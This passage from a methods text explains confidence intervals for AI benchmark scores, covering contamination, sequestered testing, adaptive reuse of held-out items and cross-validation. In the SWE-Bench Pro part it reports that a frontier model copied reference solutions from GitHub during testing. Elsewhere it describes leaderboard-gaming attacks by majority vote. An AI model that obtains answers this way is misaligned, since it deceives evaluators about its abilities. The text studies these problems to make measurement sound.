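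By contrast, the AI company Poetiq found that many language models score significantly lower on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, than on the public ones (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). Contamination is a likely cause, but scores would also drop if the semi-private tasks were harder.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

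In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen some of the tasks in training.

For the first, OpenAI audited the 138 of the 500 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). For example, some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because a model is more likely to fail tasks with broken tests.

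For the second, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's ID alone. The test showed that leaks occurred but didn't measure the share of tasks that leaked or the effect on scores, so nobody can use it to correct an interval.

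The two problems make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while an equally skilled model fails. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If all 31 solutions came from leaked knowledge, they added 6.2 points to the model's score, more than the 3.5-point half-width of an ordinary confidence interval for a score near 80%. Claude Fable 5's reported score of 95.0% means that it failed about 25 tasks, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of those passes may be good guesses about programming conventions, but memory is an obvious explanation for many of them.

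Flawed tests are a problem even without leaks, and a better interval can't fix them. The scoring rule is part of each item, so a valid interval estimates how often the model would pass similar tests, including flawed ones.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its checks had found fewer and milder leaks there. It withdrew that advice in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks.

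They also found that models can obtain answers during the test. A frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Their revised benchmark allows no outside connections while the model works, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prevent memorisation in training. The interval around the best system's 99.4%, from 98.4% to 99.8%, therefore accounts for chance but not for leaked answers.

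### Private sets and sequestered testing

A private test set keeps its items away from the people and programs that collect training data. But the tester has to send the items to the developer if the model runs on the developer's computers. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, calls a set used this way semi-private. It asks developers to agree not to retain the data and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. A separate private set is available only to a few trusted parties, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls it "theoretically free from leakage".

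ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. A narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking, but it could also mean that models are getting better at new puzzles. And if both sets leaked equally, there might never be a gap.

A model's developer may have access to benchmark problems that are hidden from the public, as OpenAI does with FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, has published only twelve of the 338 problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the others. For the hardest tier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five from the 20 it could not have seen and three from the 28.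 A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage from OpenAI's access.

Keeping problems private also means fewer people can check them. In June 2026 Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The earlier scores may have been inaccurate even if they were independent of the models' training.

NIST (2026) announced a more secure arrangement, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July. Organisations supply datasets that they have not published, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a sequestered environment, so the developers never receive the data. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests:

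| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

NIST says it will post the results of every submitted system and name the organisation that submitted it. If it does, developers won't be able to hide a bad result, which addresses the rule that a valid interval has to be published however the test turns out. In its road map, NIST (2026) also promises measures of uncertainty. The programme is still at an early stage. It launched with results from a single model, and the evaluation period began in August.

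Sequestering protects the data from the moment NIST receives them, but it can't rule out earlier sharing or developers' access to very similar material. The 10,000 genome trials would give a narrow interval, so even a small leak could matter. If many of those trials came from the same few genomes, the interval would also need to account for clustering. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page warns that results shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. Secrecy alone also doesn't stop a developer from submitting repeated versions and using each score to decide what to try next.

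## Using the same items more than once

A held-out set is independent of the model only until someone acts on its scores. Suppose a developer chooses a model using 250 items and holds out the other 250. If the developer then changes which model to report, or whether to report anything, after seeing the held-out scores, the split is undone even if no items have leaked.

### Selection after a clean split

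Suppose the developer can't decide between five finalists, so they run all five on the 250 held-out items and report the best score. If each finalist has a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the winning score is 3.4 points too high on average (1.16 × 2.9). Choosing among all twenty candidates on all 500 items, without a split, inflated the winning score by 3.8 points. There are fewer candidates now, but each score is noisier, so the split has achieved very little. The 95% interval contains the winner's true accuracy about 88% of the time. If the finalists' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the inflation is 1.8 points and coverage is about 92%.

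The developer can avoid this by choosing one finalist before using the held-out set. They could also test all five on it and use intervals wide enough to account for the five tests.

Selective publication causes a similar bias even with a single model. If a developer tests a model with a true accuracy of 70% and publishes only scores above some bar $c$, the published scores average

$$\theta + SE\times\frac{\phi(t)}{1-\Phi(t)},\qquad t=\frac{c-\theta}{SE},$$

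where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. With 250 items and the 72% bar from the earlier example, the average published score is about 73.7%. With a bar of 74%, only about 8% of results get published. They average 75.3%, and roughly a third of their intervals miss the true accuracy.

The same thing happens if many companies each test one model on their own clean held-out set and only those pleased with their scores announce them. Each company did the statistics correctly, but readers see a biased sample of the results. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that the commercial stakes of language-model rankings give developers a reason to game evaluations. Readers can't detect unpublished results from the published ones, so either companies have to commit to publishing before they test,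 or an evaluator has to post every result.

### Fixed lists and adaptive reuse

The developer named all five finalists before seeing any held-out score, so the list was fixed. Adaptive reuse begins when an earlier held-out score influences what the developer tests next. For example, the developer might see that a prompt with worked examples did well on the held-out items and include worked examples in the next prompt too.

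The difference shows up in how many candidates the developer could have ended up testing. For a model fixed in advance and $n$ independent items, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$P(|\hat p-\theta|>\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chance that at least one of several errors happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is known as the union bound. If the developer could test any of $N$ candidates, the chance that even one of them has a score off by more than $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $2Ne^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to the permitted error rate $\alpha$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives an interval half-width of

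$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With 20 fixed candidates, 10,000 items and $\alpha=0.05$, this is $\sqrt{\ln(800)/20{,}000}$, or 1.8 points.

Now suppose that the developer tests 20 candidates one after another and sees each score rounded to a whole point. There are 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100. The developer's first candidate doesn't depend on any held-out score. Their second may depend on the first score, so there are up to 101 possibilities for it, and there are up to $101^2$ for the third. Altogether,

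$$N=1+101+101^2+\dots+101^{19}\approx 1.2\times10^{38}.$$

The formula uses only the logarithm of this enormous number, which gives a half-width of 6.8 points. If the developer makes some choices at random, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of those choices. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses the same kind of counting to analyse competition leaderboards.

The next table gives half-widths in points for 10,000 items. In the yes-or-no column, the developer learns only one bit per test, such as whether the candidate scored above 75%.

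| Candidates tested | Fixed list | Adaptive, yes-or-no answers | Adaptive, scores rounded to one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 15.2 |

These worst-case bounds hold however the developer uses the earlier scores. Most developers will overfit the benchmark much less than the bounds allow, but a narrower interval is hard to justify without some knowledge of how the developer chose each candidate. For 20 candidates on a 500-item benchmark, the half-width is 8 points for a fixed list and 30 points, which is too wide to be useful, for adaptive testing with rounded scores.

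A developer can often get the narrower bound by listing the candidates in advance. Suppose they list 1,000 configurations, then use the held-out scores to choose which 20 to try. Their choices are adaptive, but every candidate they could try is on the list, so $N$ is 1,000 and the half-width is 2.3 points. The half-width grows towards 6.8 points only if they can also use the scores to come up with candidates that weren't on the list.

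Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which adaptive reuse of a test can bias scores far more than picking the best of many submissions does. The attacker submits random answers to a test of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The kept submissions agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages. With 500 questions and 100 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 60%, whereas the best single submission would score about 56%. Neither method would do better than 50% on new questions. The attack's bias grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ submissions on $n$ questions, while the bias from picking the best of $k$ grows only like $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$.

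### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that ordinary work habits can have a similar effect. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 held-out points, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen as if by coin toss, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data.

Their simulated analyst looked for features related to the label in the training set and kept those related to it in the same direction in the held-out set. A classifier built from 500 of these features was over 63% accurate on the held-out set, and an ordinary confidence interval would have extended about one percentage point on either side. The analyst had used the held-out set only to confirm findings, which many people would consider good practice.

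Dwork and colleagues' solution is to put a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out items. Applied to a benchmark, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a candidate. The program computes its score on an open set, which the developer may use freely, and on the held-out set. (The open set in the paper is the training set, but a selection set could play the same part.)
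2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the open score. It adds random noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out exactly where the held-out score lies.
3. If the scores differ by more than that, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

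As long as the open scores are about right, the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out items. The noise also makes the program differentially private, which means that replacing any one held-out item would barely change the probabilities of the program's answers. A developer who relies on those answers therefore can't fit a candidate closely to particular items.

Let $m$ be the number of questions, $\tau$ the permitted error, $\beta$ the permitted probability of failure and $B$ the budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth until the developer has asked $B$ questions on which the open score was wrong by more than $\tau/2$. The number of held-out items has to be at least of order

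$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\times\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}.$$

The first factor is roughly the sample size needed for a fixed list of $m$ questions. The second accounts for adaptivity and depends on how often the developer overfits the open set, not on how many questions they ask.

In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 points kept the analyst from overfitting, and its reported accuracies were off by up to about 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the features a weak but real relationship with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

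However, the guarantee is impractical for most benchmarks. Suppose a developer wants 20 answers accurate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. With the constants in the theorem, this takes about 4.5 million held-out items. By the counting argument above, returning scores rounded to one point, with no added noise, takes about 18,300. In theory, Thresholdout needs fewer items only when the developer asks a very large number of questions. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and they chose less cautious ones for the experiment. A developer could do the same and would probably overfit less, but the proof would no longer cover the resulting interval.

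### The Ladder

Competition organisers have an easier problem, because a leaderboard needs only the best score so far and not an accurate score for every submission. Blum and Hardt take advantage of this. They cite proofs that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can accurately score many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen submissions. Their method, the Ladder, avoids this limit by declining to score most of them:

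1. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, such as 2 points.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser compares its held-out score with the best score published so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than $\eta$, the organiser rounds it to a multiple of $\eta$ and publishes it.
4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best score.

Accuracy can rise by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times, so the participant sees only a few new numbers. The rest of the time, they learn only that they haven't improved enough. There are therefore far fewer possible histories than if the organiser published every score, and the union bound over these histories is much smaller. After $k$ submissions, the probability that the published score differs from the true accuracy of the best submission by more than $\varepsilon+\eta$ is at most

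$$\exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n+\left(\tfrac1\eta+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4k}{\eta}+1\right).$$

With a good choice of $\eta$, the error is of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. No method can do better than order $(\ln k/n)^{1/2}$, even with a fixed list.

For 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the formula gives an error for the Ladder of at most about 14 points after 20 submissions, 15 after 100 and 16 after 1,000. If every score is published, rounded to one point, the bounds are 7, 15 and 48. The Ladder's guarantee is therefore worse for a developer who tests a handful of candidates, but much better for a public competition with thousands of entries. Its main drawback for participants is that they get no credit or feedback for small but real improvements.

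A fixed step size is awkward to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that publishes a new score only if it beats the old best by more than one paired standard error. They call this use of a significance test mainly heuristic. This version resisted their attack in a simulation with 4,000 labels. They also reran a contest from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder changed the order of the top ten only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant.

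Participants with several accounts can weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

Blum and Hardt suggest that their method, the Ladder, may also explain why reuse is sometimes harmless. An analyst who checks the held-out set only to see whether the latest model scores well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder. Several large studies from 2019 found less damage from reuse than the worst-case theory allows.

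In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images, but their ranking hardly changed.

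Later models had smaller drops than earlier ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and the figure for ImageNet was 1.1. If adaptive reuse had caused the drops, later models should have had larger ones, since their developers had more earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder, but they couldn't separate the effect of reuse from the effect of harder images for any single model.

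Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because the platform usually splits each test set at random. Participants see their scores on the public part during the contest and on the private part only after it ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 points in either direction. The five with larger gaps had very small test sets, data from only a few people, or a split that wasn't random.

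The best submissions showed slightly more signs of overfitting. In the second-largest of these 34 contests, public scores among the top tenth were about one point too high. Roelofs and colleagues consider this a small effect, and it is small for the purpose of choosing a winner. But that contest had 59,657 public test examples and accuracies around 55%, so an ordinary 95% interval would be only ±0.4 points, and a one-point bias would make nearly all such intervals miss the true accuracy. They also found more large gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, although their model of chance was highly idealised. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting, which is many more than most of the benchmarks in earlier sections have.

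*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still cites these studies as surprising evidence that test-set reuse was not the main issue. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI research agents, reviews several explanations for the results. One is that problems with many possible answers are harder to attack because a random guess is rarely right. The paper also covers an idea from Arora and Zhang, who estimate overfitting by how much information is needed to describe the model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. This fits the counting argument. If 50 bits are enough to pick out a candidate in a code fixed in advance, there are at most $2^{50}$ such candidates, and the confidence interval's half-width with 10,000 items is 4.4 points however the developer found the candidate.

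### Rankings and scores

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured the effect directly on language and image models in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). For each of five benchmarks, they took eight types of model and tried 30 random training configurations of each type. They picked the best configuration once by validation score and once by test score, and compared the test scores of the two winners. If the validation and test sets are equally large, both methods pick equally good models on average, so the average difference between these test scores is the average inflation. They repeated this on 30 random splits of the data, training 36,000 models in total.

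| Benchmark | Inflation from choosing on the test set (points) | Models that overtake a rival if only they are tuned on the test set | Models that overtake a rival if all are |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
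| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The rankings survived because tuning on the test set raised every model's score by a similar amount, which requires all the developers to behave alike. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model at a time on the test set and compared it with rivals tuned on validation data, 18 of the 40 models moved ahead of at least one rival. On a real leaderboard, nobody knows how often each company looked at the test scores.

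Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation small because in 35 of the 40 cases it was less than the standard deviation of a model's score across runs with different data splits and configurations. That comparison is reasonable for judging whether a result would replicate, but less reassuring for a confidence interval. A bias of one standard error lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to about 83%, and a bias of half a standard error lowers it to 92%.

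A ranking can stay stable even when the intervals are useless, as with leaks that raise most models' scores by similar amounts. In an extreme case from the ImageNet study by Recht and colleagues, the best model had an interval of 82.5% to 83.2% on the old images. It scored 72.2% on the new ones but still ranked among the top three.

The experiment by Fregonara and colleagues is also limited evidence about today's language models. Its models had at most 142 million parameters, and it used random search, so earlier scores didn't influence the choice of the 30 configurations. The self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied are closer to adaptive reuse, because each rewrite of the instructions built on the last version that scored well. The winning instructions did score lower on new items. The leaderboard audit by Xu and colleagues also leaves the effect of adaptive reuse uncertain, because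 it assumes a fixed pool of models.

The old reassurance may not carry over to language models, because developers now get scores for many separate tasks. Allouah and Duchi show that this weakens the Ladder explanation, which relies on few submissions setting a new record on one overall score. When reasoning, coding and translation are scored separately, a submission can be the best under one weighting of the tasks and mediocre under another, so far more submissions reveal new information.

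They prove that if the number of tasks is fixed, the number of items needed in the worst case grows only like $\ln k$ for $k$ submissions. Once the number of tasks is a sufficiently large multiple of $\ln k$, the number of items needed grows like $\sqrt k$, the same rate as for answering arbitrary adaptive questions. This holds even if the leaderboard reveals only the name of an approximately best model.

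Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks or categories each. They submitted thousands of random routers, which send each question to one of two models, and combined the promising ones by majority vote. They compared two kinds of feedback. In the first, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a record. In the second, the attacker saw a router's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

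The final router never came first on the held-out items. On the reused items, it came first in 88% to 100% of trials with task scores, depending on the benchmark, and in 1% to 76% with overall scores alone. In the worst tenth of trials, the leaderboard's best score was wrong by at least 4.6 to 11.9 points with task scores and 2.0 to 7.2 points without them.

This was a deliberate attack that used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. The evidence from 2019 suggests that reuse is unlikely to cause serious errors when a benchmark reports one overall score from thousands of test items. There is no comparable evidence for a benchmark with a few hundred items, detailed feedback and an unknown number of previous evaluations, so treating reuse as harmless when computing an interval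 there is a guess.

### Testing an update on the items that chose its parent

In one situation, a developer can reuse the selection items and keep a valid error rate. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a team that picks the best of several models (the parent) and trains an update of it (the child). The team wants to know whether the child is really better before replacing the parent.

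The parent won partly by luck, so its score on the selection items is probably too high. Comparing the child with the parent on those same items therefore usually puts the child at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of paired comparisons, the bias instead favored the challenger, because it was the lucky winner and seemed to beat an equally good older model too often.

The team scores the child on the selection items and counts the items on which exactly one of the two models is right. Let $b$ be the number of repairs, where the parent was wrong and the child is right, and $c$ the number of regressions, where the reverse is true. If the two models are equally good and the team chose neither with these items, each such item is like a fair coin toss. The exact one-sided McNemar test computes the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses:

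$$p=2^{-(b+c)}\sum_{r=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{r}.$$

The team adopts the child if $p$ is at most 5%. For example, with 20 repairs and 8 regressions, $p$ is 1.8%, so the team would adopt the child.

Chen and Li prove the 5% limit on the error rate by considering individual items, because a parent score that is too high on average would not rule out failures of the test in unusual samples. Changing an item from a regression, where only the parent is right, to a repair, where only the child is right, removes one of the parent's right answers and makes it less likely to have won the selection. Samples with many repairs are therefore less common when this parent has won than they would be without selection. If the child is no better than the parent, the chance of adopting it is at most 5%, conditional on which parent won. This holds however strongly the candidates' answers to the same item are correlated.

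The proof requires several assumptions:

- The items are independent draws from one population, with no clusters of related items.
- The score on each item is right or wrong, and the team uses the same scoring rule for selection and for the test.
- The team picks the parent with the highest score and breaks ties by a fixed rule. A choice based on cost or on reading transcripts isn't covered.
- The team fixes the training recipe, data and random seeds for every possible child without using the selection items. It needs to train only the winner's child.

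Reusing the selection items gives more pairs for the same number of model runs. The team already has the parent's answers on these items, so 256 new runs give 256 pairs. On fresh items, the team has to run both models, so 256 runs give only 128 pairs. If the team can do more runs than there are selection items, it can add fresh pairs to the reused ones. For example, 334 runs then give 295 pairs, compared with 167 from fresh items alone.

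Chen and Li compared reusing items with using fresh ones in two prospective studies, in which they fixed every decision before looking at the final test results. The updates included good ones and some that they expected to do harm. One study used 48 sets of models that classify banking customers' requests, with 256 new runs each. Average accuracy was 0.23 points higher when decisions were based on reused items than on fresh ones, with an interval from −0.90 to 1.36. The other study used 64 sets of models that produce inflected forms of words, with 334 runs each, and the difference was −0.22 points, with an interval from −0.72 to 0.27. Neither study showed that reuse leads to better accuracy than a fresh test that takes the same resources.

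One reason is that the good updates improved accuracy by about 10 to 12 points on average, so the fresh test usually detected them even with fewer pairs (128 in the banking study and 167 in the other). In a retrospective analysis of 112 earlier updates, all of them real improvements but with smaller gains on average, reuse led the team to adopt 99, while a fresh test led it to adopt 86. This suggests that reuse has an advantage when improvements are harder to detect, but the evidence is weaker because Chen and Li chose part of the comparison method afterwards and included no harmful updates.

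Reuse did save some work. A team can stop early once no possible result on the remaining items would change its decision. Chen and Li calculate that on the banking task, stopping early would have saved an average of 96 of the 256 runs with reused items and 48 with fresh ones.

The guarantee can fail if the team uses the selection items to choose the update. Chen and Li give a counterexample for one such rule, though they don't claim that every adaptive method fails. For example, a team might start with a parent that was not selected at all and train twenty updates, none better than the parent. If the team tests only the update that scores highest on the reused items, luck will tend to inflate that update's score, and the team will approve a worthless update about a third of the time. A team that reads the parent's mistakes and writes training examples to fix them has a similar problem, since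 the child may do better on those items without improving on others.

Even when the assumptions hold, the test only helps decide whether to replace the parent. It gives no confidence interval for either model's accuracy, and the apparent gain is biased. In Chen and Li's main studies, the gain was on average 1.1 to 1.7 points smaller on the reused items than on independent test items. The error rate also applies only to a single update, so a team that repeats the procedure for every release will eventually adopt some updates that make the model worse.

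## Many splits and cross-validation

Cox noted that two analysts who split the same data at random can get different answers. Suppose one candidate has a true accuracy of 70% and scores highest on any 250 of the 500 items. Its score on the other 250 still varies from one split to the next, with a standard deviation of about 2.05 points.

A developer who dislikes the first result can draw another split. Loftus, in *Inference after Model Selection*, lists this among the drawbacks of data splitting. If the developer draws ten splits and publishes the highest held-out score, that score is 3.2 points too high on average (1.54 × 2.05), and its 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 86% of the time. Choosing among splits brings back the winner's curse, even though the developer kept selection and testing separate within each split.

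Readers can't see the splits that a developer discarded. In *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018) argue that statisticians should assume informal selection has happened even when it isn't reported. A developer can address this suspicion by publishing the list of held-out items before running any candidate.

Once researchers record the split, they can no longer choose a different one, but the result still depends on chance. The interval remains valid because its half-width of 5.7 points already accounts for the randomness of the split. But that randomness causes half of the variance in the held-out score, and averaging over many splits can remove most of that half.

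### What averaging changes

Suppose the developer draws $R$ random splits, picks a winner on one half of the items in each, and averages the winners' $R$ scores on the held-out halves. If different candidates win different splits, this average comes closer to estimating the selection procedure's average accuracy, and it no longer describes any single candidate.

The variance is easiest to see when the same candidate wins every split. For even splits of $n$ items, the average held-out score has variance

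$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{R}\right).$$

The 1 in the brackets is the variance from randomly drawing these $n$ items, which all the splits share, and the $1/R$ is the variance from randomly dividing them. With 500 items and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 2.9 points for one split, 2.15 for ten and 2.05 for infinitely many. In this case, averaging recovers almost all the precision that a single split loses.

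A common mistake is to treat the $R$ held-out scores as independent measurements and compute a Student's t interval from their spread. The spread between splits reflects only how the items were divided. With ten splits, this method gives a standard error of about 0.65 points when the real one is 2.15, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy about 49% of the time. With 100 splits, coverage falls to about 16%, because drawing more splits narrows the interval without adding to the developer's 500 items.

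### Cross-validation

Cross-validation is a more orderly way to use many splits. The developer divides the items into $K$ equal groups, called folds. For each fold, they run the whole training or selection procedure on the other folds and test the result on that fold. Every item is used for testing exactly once, and the cross-validation score is the average over all $n$ items.

For a model that is already fixed, the cross-validated score is just its score on all the items. Cross-validation makes a difference only when what is being tested depends on the data, as a tuned prompt does. With 500 items and five folds, a prompt tuner runs five times, on 400 items each time, and may return five different prompts, so the score is an average over the five runs.

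The item results are not independent. Bates and colleagues give the variance of the average error $\bar e$ as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{a_1}{n}+\frac{n/K-1}{n}\,a_2+\frac{n-n/K}{n}\,a_3.$$

Here $a_1$ is the variance of the error on one item. The covariance between the errors on two items is $a_2$ if the items are in the same fold, where they test the same prompt, and $a_3$ if they are in different folds, where the prompts were selected using overlapping data. The ordinary standard error assumes that $a_2$ and $a_3$ are zero. They are typically positive, so the interval is too narrow.

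Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution. Correcting the interval with estimates of the two covariances therefore relies on a variance estimate that is biased for some distributions. This is because a single run gives only one average, so if chance raises all the errors together, the results look the same as if the true error rate were higher.

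Ordinary cross-validation intervals can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classifier with 1,000 input variables and 90 observations. The 90% interval missed the true error 31% of the time, and it would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

The ordinary approach works better when the training procedure is stable, meaning that replacing one training item barely changes the result. In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) prove that under weak stability conditions the cross-validation score approximately follows a bell curve in large samples. They also provide standard errors for building intervals whose coverage approaches the right level as the sample grows. Bates and colleagues warn that stability may fail when samples are small or the model has many parameters. It may also fail when a prompt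 tuner chooses between nearly tied prompts, because replacing one item can change which prompt wins, and the new winner may get different questions right even if it is equally accurate.

Even a valid interval may be for the wrong quantity. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) distinguishes the average error of the $K$ models that the folds produced from the expected value of that average over new samples. The intervals of Bayle and colleagues are for the first. As with a single split, neither quantity is the accuracy of a final prompt that the developer gets by rerunning the tuner on all the items.

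Bates and colleagues prove that, in linear regression with normally distributed errors and a given set of inputs, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error. If two laboratories measured the same inputs but got different random errors in their outcomes, each could judge its own model equally well by the other's cross-validation score. The score is a better guide to the average error of models trained on other samples. With plenty of data and few parameters, that average is nearly equal to the fitted model's true error.

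### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation doesn't prevent the winner's curse if the developer uses it to choose a tuner. A developer who compares twenty tuners by their cross-validation scores and publishes the highest score has again selected and measured on the same items.

Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the selection for each outer fold. The developer tunes and compares all the candidates using only the items outside that fold, often with a second round of cross-validation, and then tests the winner on the fold. The average over the outer folds estimates how well the whole procedure performs, including its final choice. The main drawback is that the developer has to repeat the entire search for every fold. The interval also has the same problem with overlapping data as before.

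Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different method, which repeats cross-validation on many subsamples to estimate how far the cross-validation score typically is from the fitted model's true error. They use that estimate to widen the interval. In many of their examples, this brought coverage close to the intended level where ordinary cross-validation intervals had failed. The method corrects the interval for one training procedure but doesn't address a choice among several.

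### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues, who tuned prompts on MMLU-Pro, propose a method called SIREN that averages over splits without repeating the search. It works as follows:

1. A tuner searches for good prompts using a small set of development items, 100 in the main experiments. It leaves a shortlist of ten prompts for random search, or six for DSPy, a program that writes and optimises prompts. The developer then freezes the shortlist.
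2. The developer runs every prompt on the shortlist on a separate pool of items, with 1,251 mathematics questions or 1,101 law questions.
3. They divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
4. They give each prompt a weight based on its score $s_k$ on the scoring half. The weights come from the softmax function, with a temperature $\tau$ that controls how strongly they favour the best prompt:
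$$q_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_\ell e^{s_\ell/\tau}}.$$
5. They multiply each prompt's held-out score by its weight and add up the results.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 with ten random splits and average the ten results.

The estimate applies to someone who picks a prompt at random, using the weights as probabilities. Zhang and colleagues call this soft selection. In hard selection, the top-scoring prompt gets all the weight.

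To compute the interval, the developer works out how much each item contributes to the final estimate. An item affects the weights in some splits and the held-out scores in others, and its contribution $\psi_i$ combines both effects over all ten splits. The developer then draws a random number $\zeta_i$ for each item from the standard normal distribution and computes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\zeta_i\,(\psi_i-\bar\psi),$$

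where $M$ is the number of items in the pool and $\bar\psi$ is the average contribution. The spread of 2,000 such results gives the width of the interval. Because each item has a single random number for all ten splits, the calculation accounts for the fact that the splits share items, unlike a t interval. Ignoring an item's effect on the weights lowered coverage to as little as 91.7% in one set of simulations, while the full calculation stayed between 94.3% and 95.3%.

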